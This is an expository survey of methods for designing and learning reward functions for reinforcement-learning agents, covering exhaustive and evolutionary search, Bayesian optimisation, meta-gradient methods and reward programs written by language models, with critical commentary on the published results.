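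Fixing the entry at 1 for the event that raises fitness would save more, shrinking the seven-entry search by a factor of 21. But it would also rule out good candidates. For some lifetimes in Fish-or-Bait, the best reward function penalized eating fish, and in the corridors the bonus for inverse recency had to be almost seven times the reward for eating.

Scaling rewards can also change how some agents behave. Under the softmax rule, larger rewards make the agent less random. A table whose entries start at 1 is very optimistic if rewards are around 0.01 and makes little difference if they are around 100.

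Adding a constant to every reward needs more care. In a life that isn't divided into episodes, a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, so the best policies stay the same. Singh and colleagues use this to argue that limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 gives up little generality. But a constant can still change how a learner explores, since subtracting a little from every reward has the same effect as optimistic starting values. A designer who leaves constants out of the search would have to try different starting values instead, which moves a factor from N to K and saves nothing. (If episodes can end early, a constant may even change the best policy, since a bonus on every step gives the agent a reason to put off the end.)

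Rewarding a few features instead of individual states shrinks the search by far the most. The grid with food and water has 144 states. If each state had its own reward, there would be 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible reward functions even if each reward could take only two values. Rewards based on hunger and thirst need four numbers, and the planner in the corridors needed two. However, the search can find only reward functions that use the chosen features, so the designer has to know roughly what matters before the search begins.

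### What the hardness proofs cover

A slow method doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a cleverer method might be fast. But for two related problems, there are proofs that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

Abel and colleagues proved that finding rewards that express an aim in a known environment is NP-hard when the rewards must come from a fixed, finite set of values.

The other is in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022). Here the designer starts with an existing reward function and pays for every change to it. The aim is to make the agent adopt some policy from an admissible set as cheaply as possible. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases with an optimal value of at most ξ from cases where it exceeds

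ξ · √( (|S| · |A|)^(1−p) )

The theorem applies to the case where the weighting parameter λ is zero, so only the cost of the change counts. With 10,000 state-action pairs and a small p, the factor after ξ is close to 100, so even a very rough estimate of the cost is hard to compute in general. The proof encodes an NP-complete problem, which is to cover each element of a set exactly once using subsets of three elements. In the environments it constructs, the agent reaches a final state in three steps whatever it does, so the difficulty doesn't come from long episodes.

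Both results assume an agent that finds an optimal or near-optimal policy for whatever reward it receives, so neither applies to a Q-learner with a lifetime of 20,000 steps. A hardness proof for the general optimal reward problem is not easy to find in the literature.

Trial and error can't solve the fully general problem quickly, because the definition allows any agent, including one that behaves sensibly only if its seven rewards match a hidden combination. For such an agent, a search that sees only each candidate's fitness would have to try half the candidates on average before finding the right one. Real learners are rarely like that. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, fitness rose towards a thirst penalty of 0.04 and fell beyond it, so a candidate's score helped predict its neighbors' scores. Searches that test fewer candidates depend on regularities of this kind.

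### Evolving programs

*Genetic programming* keeps a population of small programs, scores each one, and builds the next generation by altering and recombining those that scored well. Niekum used a genetic programming system called PushGP to search for reward functions in the Hungry-Thirsty world. PushGP evolves programs whose instructions take numbers from a stack and put their results back on it. In principle, these programs can express any computable function. For example, a program might multiply the agent's thirst by −0.04 and add 1 if the agent has just eaten.

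When the programs received only hunger and thirst as inputs, as in the original experiment, the evolved reward led to higher fitness than the best one from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to evolution being able to refine the numbers rather than having to pick from a list of preset values.

He then added the agent's x and y coordinates as inputs. In a table, this would raise the number of entries from 4 to 144. Evolution was slower at first, but it caught up at around the tenth generation and ended with a slightly better reward function. Food and water are in different places in each life but always in corners, so a reward function could use position to treat corner cells differently from the rest without knowing which corner has the food. Niekum doesn't say whether the evolved function did this.

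In two further tests, he added irrelevant inputs, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Two such inputs multiply the size of a table by 25, and four multiply it by 625. The evolutionary search slowed down relatively little. A program can leave out an irrelevant input, whereas a table needs an entry for every combination of input values.

Niekum presents these early results as curves in a two-page paper. He doesn't compare the number of simulated lives that the two searches used, so the paper shows that evolution found better rewards but not how much computation it saved. The scores also come from the same small family of worlds that guided the search.

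*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) describes three classes of problems where such a search might be especially useful: distributions of environments, environments that change over time, and short lifetimes. The step condition of the Boxes experiment belongs to all three.

### Programs for curiosity, and stopping early

With modern learning algorithms, evaluating a single candidate may take millions of steps. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) therefore tried to use as little computation as possible on bad candidates. They searched for programs that compute a curiosity reward, which is extra reward for experiences that help an agent explore. As in the optimal reward problem, their objective was lifetime reward averaged over environments and over the random events in each one.

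Each program is a network of at most seven building blocks. Some blocks store recent experience, some compare two quantities, and some are neural networks that keep learning during the agent's life. No block refers to a particular world, and the program builds a neural network suited to the agent's input, whether that is images or a list of numbers. The same program can therefore run in worlds with quite different observations and actions, unlike a table of rewards.

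The researchers discarded some programs without running any reinforcement learning. To find duplicates, they gave two programs the same random seed and the same fake data for tens of steps and checked whether the outputs matched. They also removed programs whose networks could reach a perfect score without using the data. For example, a network trained to make its output as small as possible can learn to output zero for every input. This left about 52,000 programs.

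The first real test was a cheap one, a grid world in which the agent lived for 2,500 steps and the score was the number of different cells it visited. Two methods reduced the cost of this stage further:

- After each batch of results, the search predicted the scores of untried programs from how often each type of block occurred in them, using the ten most similar programs already tested. It ran the most promising program 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the true scores, but the researchers estimated that trying half the programs in this order would find 88 per cent of the top 1 per cent.
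- The search stopped a program partway through its life if its score was clearly below what the best programs had reached at the same point. The margin allowed for variation among the best programs and between runs of the new one.

The researchers tested 26,000 programs in ten hours on 32 graphics processors, equivalent to 13 days on one. About 0.5 per cent of the programs in the search space did significantly better than the rest.

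The best 2,000 programs went on to two harder tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up the two-link arm Acrobot, with lives of 37,500 and 50,000 steps. The top 16 then controlled two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper", for 500,000 steps. Ignoring early stopping, and using the numbers of trials that the paper gives, these stages add up to about 0.7 billion steps. Running all 52,000 programs twice on each robot would have taken 104 billion. (Both figures are arithmetic from the published settings, and they leave out a separate search for a way to combine curiosity with the task reward.)

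Early stopping risks discarding a reward whose benefits appear late. In the Fish-or-Bait world, the agent with the best reward for a life of 26,000 steps needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and until then an agent that settled for worms was ahead. A search that compared the two at step 10,000 might have thrown out the better reward. Alet et al. accept a similar risk when they use an easy world to decide which programs to try in hard ones, but they argue that programs that succeed only in the hard worlds tend to be less general.

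The winning program in the grid has only five blocks. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, and gives a high reward when the network's predictions for the current state and the next one differ a lot. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this idea, which the researchers believe is new.

To combine the curiosity reward i with the task reward r, they used a formula found by a separate search on the spacecraft task:

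r̂ = [ (1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r ] / (1 + i)

At the start of the agent's life, when t is 0, this equals i, so the agent pursues only curiosity. The weight on the task reward then grows steadily until the agent's life ends at time T.

Programs that did well in the grid usually did well elsewhere. Of those that scored above 400 there, more than 90 per cent also performed well on the spacecraft and Acrobot tasks. On the two robots, the results were as follows, with each range covering one standard deviation around the mean reward per episode:

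| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Top 16 programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

A search in one small grid found rewards that work about as well on robots as the ones researchers had designed by hand, but none that work better. That is impressive transfer for so little computation, though there were only two trials per program. The first row is also a weaker comparison than it looks. With i equal to zero, the formula reduces to (t/T) · r, so the agent without curiosity received almost none of the task reward early in life, whereas an ordinary agent would receive all of it from the start.

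### Choosing the next weights from earlier trials

When the terms of a reward function are fixed and only their weights are open, the search can use a method designed for functions that are expensive to evaluate. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores of the candidates tried so far. For any untried set of weights θ, the model predicts a score and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule is to try next the weights with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y⋆:

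EI(θ) = 𝔼[ max(0, f(θ) − y⋆) ]

Here f(θ) is the unknown score. The value is high where the model predicts a good score, and where its prediction is uncertain enough that a good score is possible. The search then trains an agent with those weights, adds the result to its data and repeats.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied a closely related method to four simulated tasks. An ant, a two-legged walker and a humanoid had to walk, and in the fourth task the humanoid had to stand up. The reward functions had weights for progress, the effort of moving, staying alive and, except in the walker, hard impacts. The search trained up to 1,000 agents per task in batches of 100. The first batch used random reward weights, and later candidates came from a Gaussian process, not from mutation as the title suggests. A grid with 21 levels for each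 of four weights would have had 194,481 candidates, so the search tried about 0.5% as many.

The search still took a lot of computation. With Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one of the two learning algorithms, each agent trained for 2 million steps, for a total of up to 2 billion. With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a humanoid agent needed about 158 million steps, so 1,000 agents need about 1.6 × 10¹¹, nearly as many as in the Boxes calculation. Each of these steps also requires simulating a body with 17 controls.

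Faust and colleagues tested whether the same computation is better used to tune the reward or the learning algorithm. One search adjusted the reward weights and left the learning parameters at their default values, so K was 1. The other kept the standard reward and adjusted the learning parameters. With SAC, tuning the reward gave better results on all four tasks. The differences were small on the simpler ones, but the walking humanoid went 489 per cent farther. With PPO, tuning the reward gave better results only for the walker and the walking humanoid.

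The best weights for the walking humanoid, when distance was the measure of success, depended on the learning algorithm:

| Algorithm | Speed | Effort | Impacts | Staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| PPO | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

This fits the earlier evidence that an optimal reward is specific to a particular agent. But the support is weak, because each row comes from one search, and quite different weights might score almost equally well.

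On the standing task, the search needed a fitness measure that gave credit for partial success. Few agents reached the full height of about 1.4 metres. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A measure that counted only full success would have scored all of these agents as failures, and the search could not have ranked them. Faust and her co-authors therefore used height itself as the measure, but no agent selected for height stood up fully. With SAC, the search that used the standard reward as its fitness measure produced an agent that stood, but it kept falling over and getting up again.

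In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose the terms of the reward function and Bayesian optimisation to set their weights. A term's uncertainty is the share of the proposed reward functions that leave it out. If the language model writes 16 reward functions for a task and a term appears in only four of them, its uncertainty is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Before training any agents, the method drops reward functions that repeat the same terms.

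The uncertainties also enter the search for weights. Yang and colleagues multiply the expected improvement by

exp( −Σⱼ Uⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⋆)² )

where Uⱼ is the uncertainty of term j and θⱼ⋆ its weight in the best candidate so far. Changing a weight by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.90 if the term's uncertainty is 0.1, and by 0.41 if it is 0.9. The search therefore spends less effort on the exact weights of unusual terms, on the assumption that fitness changes only gradually with them. Yet when the researchers removed terms with an uncertainty above 0.9 from a reward function, agents learned worse. The two can be reconciled if an unusual term has to be present but its precise weight matters little, which the experiments don't test separately.

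The comparison was with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model chooses both the terms and the weights. These are the average numbers of training runs per task that each method used to reach its best reward:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Eureka | Yang and colleagues | Share of Eureka's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac | 9 | 68.7 | 39.5 | 58% |
| Dexterity | 20 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 72% |
| ManiSkill2 | 6 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 33% |

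Yang and colleagues report that their method needs 52.4 per cent of Eureka's simulations. That figure weights the three benchmarks equally. Weighting every task equally raises it to about 61 per cent, because the largest benchmark shows the smallest saving. With the same number of simulations as Eureka, the new method also led to better agents. On the Dexterity tasks, for example, their success rate was 0.675, compared with 0.466 for Eureka's.

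Bayesian optimisation accounts for part of this. The results were worse when the language model chose the weights in a separate step, with the same number of simulations. The researchers' use of uncertainty made a smaller difference. On the Isaac tasks, their version matched or beat standard Bayesian optimisation with 80 per cent of the samples.

Both studies ran a separate search for each task, so M was effectively 1. A search for one reward function to serve a whole family of tasks would have to train agents in many worlds for every set of weights. Each training run would return a single score, which doesn't show which weight to change or in which direction.

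## Learning a reward function by gradient

Unlike a single fitness score, a derivative shows whether to raise or lower a reward weight and how much that weight matters. If a small change in the weight slightly changes the agent's behavior, and this slightly changes its fitness, the derivative is approximately the change in fitness divided by the change in the weight. One calculation can give the derivatives for all the weights, which makes it possible to search over reward functions with thousands of them.

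Learning a reward function by gradient requires the agent's behavior to change smoothly with the reward. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value keeps taking the same action as the reward changes, until another action's value becomes higher and the agent suddenly switches. Gradient methods therefore use agents that choose actions with probabilities that vary continuously with the actions' values, usually by the softmax rule.

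Let θ stand for the parameters of the agent's policy and η for the parameters of its reward function. In the inner loop, the agent changes θ to increase J, its expected return under the current reward:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J(θ, η)

The outer loop changes η to increase fitness, using a step size β of its own:

η′ = η + β ∇_η F(θ′)

Fitness F depends on the reward only through what the agent has learned, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

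∇_η F(θ′) = ∇_θ′ F(θ′) · ∂θ′/∂η

The first factor is how the policy affects fitness. The second is how the reward affects the agent's last update. The designer can calculate this second factor because they know the update formula.

### One step on a two-armed bandit

The smallest example is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers. Pulling the left lever adds 1 to fitness, and pulling the right one adds nothing. The agent pulls the left lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a logistic function whose slope is p(1 − p). Its only reward is a bonus of η for pulling left, so J = ηp and F = p.

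Suppose that θ and η are both 0 and α is 1. Then p is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. The inner update gives θ′ = 0 + 1 × η × 0.25, or 0.25η. The agent learns nothing without a bonus, but θ′ would rise by 0.25 for each unit of bonus, and fitness would rise by 0.25 for each unit of θ′. The derivative of fitness with respect to the bonus is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

A direct trial confirms this. With a bonus of 0.1, θ′ is 0.025 and the agent pulls left with probability 0.50625, an increase of 0.0625 × 0.1.

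Most agents have to estimate these slopes from experience, and the estimates are noisy. The standard estimate multiplies the return by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. Here that gradient is 0.5 for a left pull. If the agent uses one pull for the inner update and another for the outer one, the estimate is 0.25 when both pulls are left and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the correct value, 0.0625, but its standard deviation is 0.108, and on average three out of four estimates are zero. Averaging 64 independent estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.014.

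### Adjusting a planner's reward while it acts

Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied the idea to planning agents in 2010 with Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD). In his dissertation, Sorg describes it as the first algorithm designed to improve the reward during a single lifetime. A planner has no policy parameters of its own, so the reward weights determine its policy directly. PGRD therefore differentiates the plan instead of a learning update.

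For a planner that looks H steps ahead, the gradient of an action value is

∇Q^H(s, a) = ∇r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) ∇Q^(H−1)(s′, b⋆)

where b⋆ is the best action in s′ according to the plan. This has the same form as the planning calculation, so the agent can do both in one pass. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇Q has a simple meaning: for each feature, it is the discounted total that the agent expects to collect if it follows its plan.

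The agent turns its action values into probabilities μ by the softmax rule, acts, and receives the designer's own reward r_F. It then makes two updates:

z ← ξz + ∇_η log μ(a)

η ← η + α (r_F z − λη)

The vector z keeps a fading record of which weights favored the agent's recent actions. When the designer's reward arrives, those weights grow. The constant ξ sets how slowly the record fades, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

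A full planning tree has about (|S||A|)^H branches, with or without PGRD. The gradient adds one number per reward weight at each branch, so time and memory grow linearly with the number of weights. One of Sorg's reward functions had 324 weights, and an exhaustive search over them would have to test about 10⁹⁷ candidates even if each weight could take only two values.

Sorg proves that under certain conditions the weights converge with probability 1 to stable points of an approximate gradient, which are typically local optima. The conditions include a fixed model, a finite set of internal states, a positive λ, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem doesn't cover his experiments, which used a constant step size and set λ to zero, and in some of which the agent was still learning its model. The experiments are still evidence that the method works in practice.

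The first experiment used the three corridors with the worm in view, where a planner that looks seven steps ahead can foresee every meal and needs no special reward. At every smaller depth tested, agents that adjusted their rewards ate more than those that kept the designer's reward. With 324 weights, one for each combination of observation and action, agents at all depths approached the best possible performance. With only four features, two of them measures of recency, agents that looked four to six steps ahead approached it sooner, but shallower planners levelled off below it.

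Sorg also gave some agents a model that left out the walls between the corridors. PGRD eventually overcame this error at every depth, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. When he hid the worm, planning did worse than not planning with the designer's reward but better with an adjusted one. On the Acrobot task, the best agent combined an adjusted reward with a seven-step plan. Sorg chose the step size and ξ separately for each depth, and the learning curves don't include the steps spent choosing them.

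### Working backwards through a whole life

PGRD fits a reward to one planner in one world. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) looked for a reward for a learner that faces a distribution of worlds. This is harder because the reward affects every correction to the learner's table, and each correction affects later actions and corrections.

Their agent chose actions by the softmax rule and learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that bases its estimates on the actions the agent is likely to take rather than the best ones. The researchers ran it for one lifetime in a randomly drawn world and recorded every step. They then worked through the record from the last step to the first, calculating how fitness depended on each table entry and, through the entries, on each reward. Engineers use the same method, called back-propagation through time, to train neural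 networks with memory. The researchers changed the reward once, then started a new agent in another world.

In the Boxes world, the gradient method learned a reward within 30 lives. Agents with this reward had a total fitness of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the reward that Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple hand-written one. This shows that the gradient method can find a competitive reward with far less computation, but not that it finds better ones, because the two best totals differ by only 3 per cent and Singh and colleagues had chosen their reward for a Q-learner. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, the method took more than 100 lives, which ran in minutes, and did slightly worse than the exhaustive search.

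On Boxes, the learned reward worked very well for some box locations and poorly for others, so its results varied more than those of the exhaustive search. The average does not show this variation. A designer who cared about the worst case would have had to differentiate a different objective.

Dabney and Barto also tested using the optimal value function as the reward. In a simple grid with three rooms, it did worse than random negative rewards. The agent's visits were concentrated at a single state short of the goal, and Dabney and Barto suggest that it was looping through rewarding states instead of going to the goal. Using the same values as a shaping potential worked well.

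### Rewards for neural networks

Both methods so far used small worlds. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied the chain rule to agents whose policy is a neural network. A second network computes an intrinsic reward from the observation and the action. The agent learns from the game score plus this reward multiplied by a small constant λ, while the reward network learns from the score alone.

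In principle, each outer update needs a fresh episode played with the new policy θ′. To save experience, the researchers reused the old episode and multiplied each term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which is a further approximation. In the bandit, using the same single pull for both factors would give an average of 0.125, twice the true derivative, because both factors are large on the same pulls. Averaging each factor over many steps before multiplying them keeps the error small.

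The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent with the learned reward beat the same agent without it on all 15 games, by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. On 13 games, it also beat an agent that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the best of up to 24 settings for each game, while the plain agent kept its default settings and the constant bonus had been tuned on only two games.

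The tests on five simulated robots are cleaner because they used one setting throughout. To make the task harder, the researchers delayed the ordinary reward, giving agents the accumulated amount every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved performance on four robots and reduced it on the fifth, the four-legged ant. Compared with agents trained on both rewards, agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The learned reward evidently contained information about the task, since a constant bonus alone would give an agent no reason to move forward.

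In these experiments, the reward changes alongside a single agent during that agent's lifetime. Its gradient also measures only how one update changes the return of an episode, so nothing in it encourages exploration whose benefits appear several episodes later.

### One reward for many lives

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to the original problem of finding a single reward function for a distribution of tasks. Each life consists of many episodes, and only the reward function carries over from one life to the next. The agent starts each life with a random policy and learns only from the intrinsic reward. Fitness is the *lifetime return*, the discounted sum of the task's own rewards across all the episodes in a life.

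That function is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. Its input is the agent's entire history, including earlier episodes and the task rewards received in them. The researchers trained it in four small grid worlds:

| World | What varies | Episodes per life | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Location of an invisible goal | 200 | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
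| Random ABC | Values of objects A, B and C | 50 | Trying A and C, then choosing the better one, and always avoiding B |
| Key-Box | Values of three boxes that need a key | 5,000 | Fetching the key before going to a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Becoming less committed to the best object shortly before a swap |

The network learned to reward novelty in Empty Rooms without being programmed to, because looking for an undiscovered goal had been worthwhile in earlier lives. It stopped rewarding novelty once the agent found the goal, while a standard novelty bonus kept rewarding exploration. In the Key-Box world, agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open a box.

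The learned reward had an advantage in these comparisons because the other agents had no access to earlier lives. Training the reward for Empty Rooms took 200,000 outer updates, each using 64 parallel lives with five inner updates of eight steps per life. That comes to about half a billion steps, calculated from the published settings. The reward network also had a memory that the policy lacked, and performance fell badly when the network could see only the current step. As with the recency bonus in the three corridors, a reward that depends on past steps can make up for an agent's lack of memory.

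Two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward are fairer comparisons. RL² trains a recurrent policy network across whole lifetimes, so that it learns through its memory. MAML trains a starting policy that can be adapted to a new task in a few updates. RL² did better than the learned reward at first because its agents could already move around, but agents with the learned reward eventually reached a similar level and ended up ahead of MAML.

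The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers altered the agent. In Random ABC, they reversed the effects of the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. RL² and MAML then did poorly, while new agents could still learn from the old reward, which depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. The reward also helped agents with four extra diagonal moves, and it helped a Q-learner, although the researchers had trained the reward using a different learning algorithm. These results don't contradict the earlier evidence that the best reward is specific to one agent, since a reward can help a second agent without being the best one for that agent.

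Zheng and colleagues summarize this as a reward capturing "what" an agent should strive for and a policy capturing "how" to behave. The tests support this claim for new actions and a new learner in one five-by-five room. They don't include new kinds of objects or a world where the agent should pursue a different goal.

### What the gradient leaves out

The chain rule at the start of this section covers a single inner update, but a life in Empty Rooms can contain 2,500 updates. In the bandit, if the bonus starts at zero, the derivative of fitness after n updates is 0.0625 × n, because each update adds 0.0625. Differentiating through only the last update, which is called *truncation*, gives 0.0625 for any n, which has the correct sign here but is too small by a factor of n.

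It can also give the wrong direction. In Random ABC, object A is worth between −1 and 1 and object C between 0 and 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. Going to A for the first time gives an average of 0, whereas going to C gives 0.25, so an outer loop that looks only at the current episode will discourage trying A. But an agent that has tried both can choose the better one, which is worth 0.396 on average. Trying A costs 0.25 once and then gains about 0.146 in every later episode, so it pays for itself after two. (These figures ignore discounting.)

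Zheng and his co-authors followed the gradient through only five updates. To account for later rewards, they trained another network to predict the rest of the lifetime return from the agent's history, and added its prediction at the end of each five-update window. In three of the four worlds, including Random ABC, this worked better than using the return of the current episode. But the gradient still leaves out how a reward given now will change the agent's policy six or more updates later. The outer discount factor was 0.99, so a task reward 1,000 steps away had almost no weight. A reward whose benefit comes as late as that of the fishing reward in Fish-or-Bait would be hard to find this way.

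Memory is the main reason to truncate. Working backwards through an update requires the parameters the agent had at that point. For a policy with a million four-byte parameters, storing the parameters alone for 2,500 updates would take 10 gigabytes in each of the 64 parallel lives, compared with 20 megabytes for five updates.

Even with plenty of memory, gradients computed through the agent's whole life can become extremely large or small, because the chain rule multiplies one factor for each update. A hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000, and a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. Dabney and Barto found that their gradients tended to blow up or vanish in this way.

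Gradient search also needs a starting reward that gives the agent some fitness. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, agents with a random reward often went their whole lives without eating, which left no gradient to follow. Dabney and Barto dealt with this by taking a partly random step and trying again. They also found local optima, which are rewards that no small change improves even though a better reward exists elsewhere. These became more common in more complex worlds. Fish-or-Bait probably has two, one reward that favors worms and one that favors fish, with worse rewards in between. Unlike an exhaustive search, which would compare both, a gradient search finds whichever is uphill from its starting point.

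### Learning the update rule instead

The same mathematics can improve other parts of the agent. If the inner update has its own adjustable parameters, the outer loop can learn the update rule and leave the reward unchanged. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a search could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a post about a 2021 paper, Google Research judged that the rules neural networks had learned until then were too opaque and too specific to their training domains to generalize.

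Later results have made the second half of that judgment out of date. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes work published in *Nature* in which a "meta-network" replaces the hand-written learning rule. The meta-network receives the agent's predictions and the environment's rewards and determines how the agent should change. Some of the predictions have no predefined meaning, so the outer loop can learn how to use them. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares one meta-network, and the meta-gradient adjusts it to improve their performance. To fit this into memory, the researchers used several techniques, including checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed.

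Oh and colleagues trained a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an interquartile mean (the mean after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores) of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. Because the search used the same games, this score is weak evidence of transfer. Better evidence comes from benchmarks that the search did not use, including ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and the dungeon game NetHack. They report that the rule performed well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents much larger than those in the search. A second rule, Disco103, which they trained on a wider range of environments, performed even better.

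Update rules therefore have much broader evidence of transfer than learned rewards, whose best test took place in one small room. The comparison is indirect, because the 2025 work used far more computation and none of these studies tests a learned reward and a learned rule on the same held-out tasks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that even comparisons among ways of learning the rule were scarce until recently.

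Learned rewards and learned update rules should also transfer differently. Disco57 can work in a new game because the game supplies its own score, and the rule only has to turn that score into learning. A learned reward encodes what is worth pursuing, such as fetching the key first, which helps in worlds where that holds and misleads the agent in others. However, a designer can give a learned reward to an existing Q-learner without changing how it learns, whereas a learned rule replaces the learning algorithm. Transferring the reward is therefore better when the agent changes and the goal stays the same, and transferring the update rule is better when the goal changes but every new task comes with a usable score.

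Neither is easy to inspect. Zheng and colleagues had to plot the rewards along sample paths to find out what their network encouraged, and a designer who wanted to remove its penalty for object B couldn't do so by deleting a line of code.

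## Reward functions written by language models

A reward function written as a program is easier to edit. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write such *reward programs*. These models learn from huge amounts of text and code, so they can propose a plausible reward for a new task before any agent has tried it. The designer still has to supply the fitness function.

### The basic loop

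Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out the loop that most later systems follow:

1. The language model receives the environment's source code, without any reward code, and a short description of the task.
2. It writes 16 reward programs. Each one computes several terms, such as a reward for being near the goal, and combines them into a single number.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains an agent with each program that runs without errors, and the fitness function scores the result.
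4. A script lists how fitness and each term of the best program changed during training.
5. The language model receives the best program and this list, and writes 16 new programs.

The search stops after five rounds and keeps the program with the highest fitness. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, which took up to 400 training runs.

The list in step 4 matters because a fitness score shows whether a reward worked but not why. If one term hardly changes during training, for example, the agent probably isn't learning from it. When the researchers gave the language model only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

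One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. The revised version was

r = 0.5 e^(−30d) + 0.3 e^(−10f) − 0.2 v

where d measures how far the object is from its target orientation, f is the distance to the nearest fingertip, and v is a penalty for spinning the object. The second term is now highest when a finger touches the object. But the penalty has a mistake of its own. At rotation speeds ω above 0.5, v is e^(−5(ω − 0.5)), which is close to 1 just above the threshold and only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so fast spinning costs almost nothing. Anyone who reads the program can find both mistakes.

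The generated rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83 per cent). The learning algorithm kept settings that suited the human-written rewards, so it did not favour the generated ones.

More than a decade earlier, Niekum and colleagues had evolved reward programs by making random changes. A language model can instead choose a change that addresses a particular problem. In Eureka, two rounds of 16 programs led to better rewards than 32 first attempts, so the feedback between rounds helped.

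*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had presented a similar system a month earlier. An expert describes the environment to the language model as a compact set of Python classes. A person can then watch videos of the trained agent and say what to change. Even without this feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

### Learning more from each attempt

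Eureka gives its language model only the best program from the previous round. Each of the other 15 training runs takes as much compute as the best one, but the next prompt leaves out their results. Most newer systems are designed to use more of this information.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep all the attempts in a tree. Each node is a reward program with its training results, and its children are revisions of it. To choose a program to revise, the search starts at the top and moves at each level to the child s with the highest value of

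(Q(s) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ [ √( 2 ln(N_p + 1) / N(s) ) + v(s) ]

Q(s) moves towards the best score found among the program's revisions, and Q_min and Q_max rescale it to between 0 and 1. N(s) counts the visits to this program and N_p the visits to its parent, so the square root favours programs the search has rarely visited. The last term, v(s), is based on the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert agent. It helps early on, when every program may score close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, shifting the emphasis from exploring to refining.

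This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The language model can revise the chosen program in five ways: changing its terms, changing their weights, borrowing terms from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the series of revisions that led to it, or writing a program with a different structure.

With GPT-4o-mini as the language model and 80 reward programs per task, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 on seven tasks, compared with 0.63 for Eureka. On this scale, 0 is the result with the fitness-based reward and 1 is the result with the human-written reward.

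Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep parts of programs instead of whole ones. Their reward is a weighted sum of modules, each of which covers one aspect of the task:

r(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ mₖ(s, a)

The modules stay in a pool from one round to the next, and the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite them individually. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, the search returns to the earlier pool. Yang and colleagues' earlier Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process used Bayesian optimisation to set the weights. Liu and colleagues instead combine the language model's suggestions with the correlation between each module's reward and fitness during training. That correlation is only a rough guide to a module's usefulness. For example, a reward for touching an object may rise only because other terms have made the agent more skilful.

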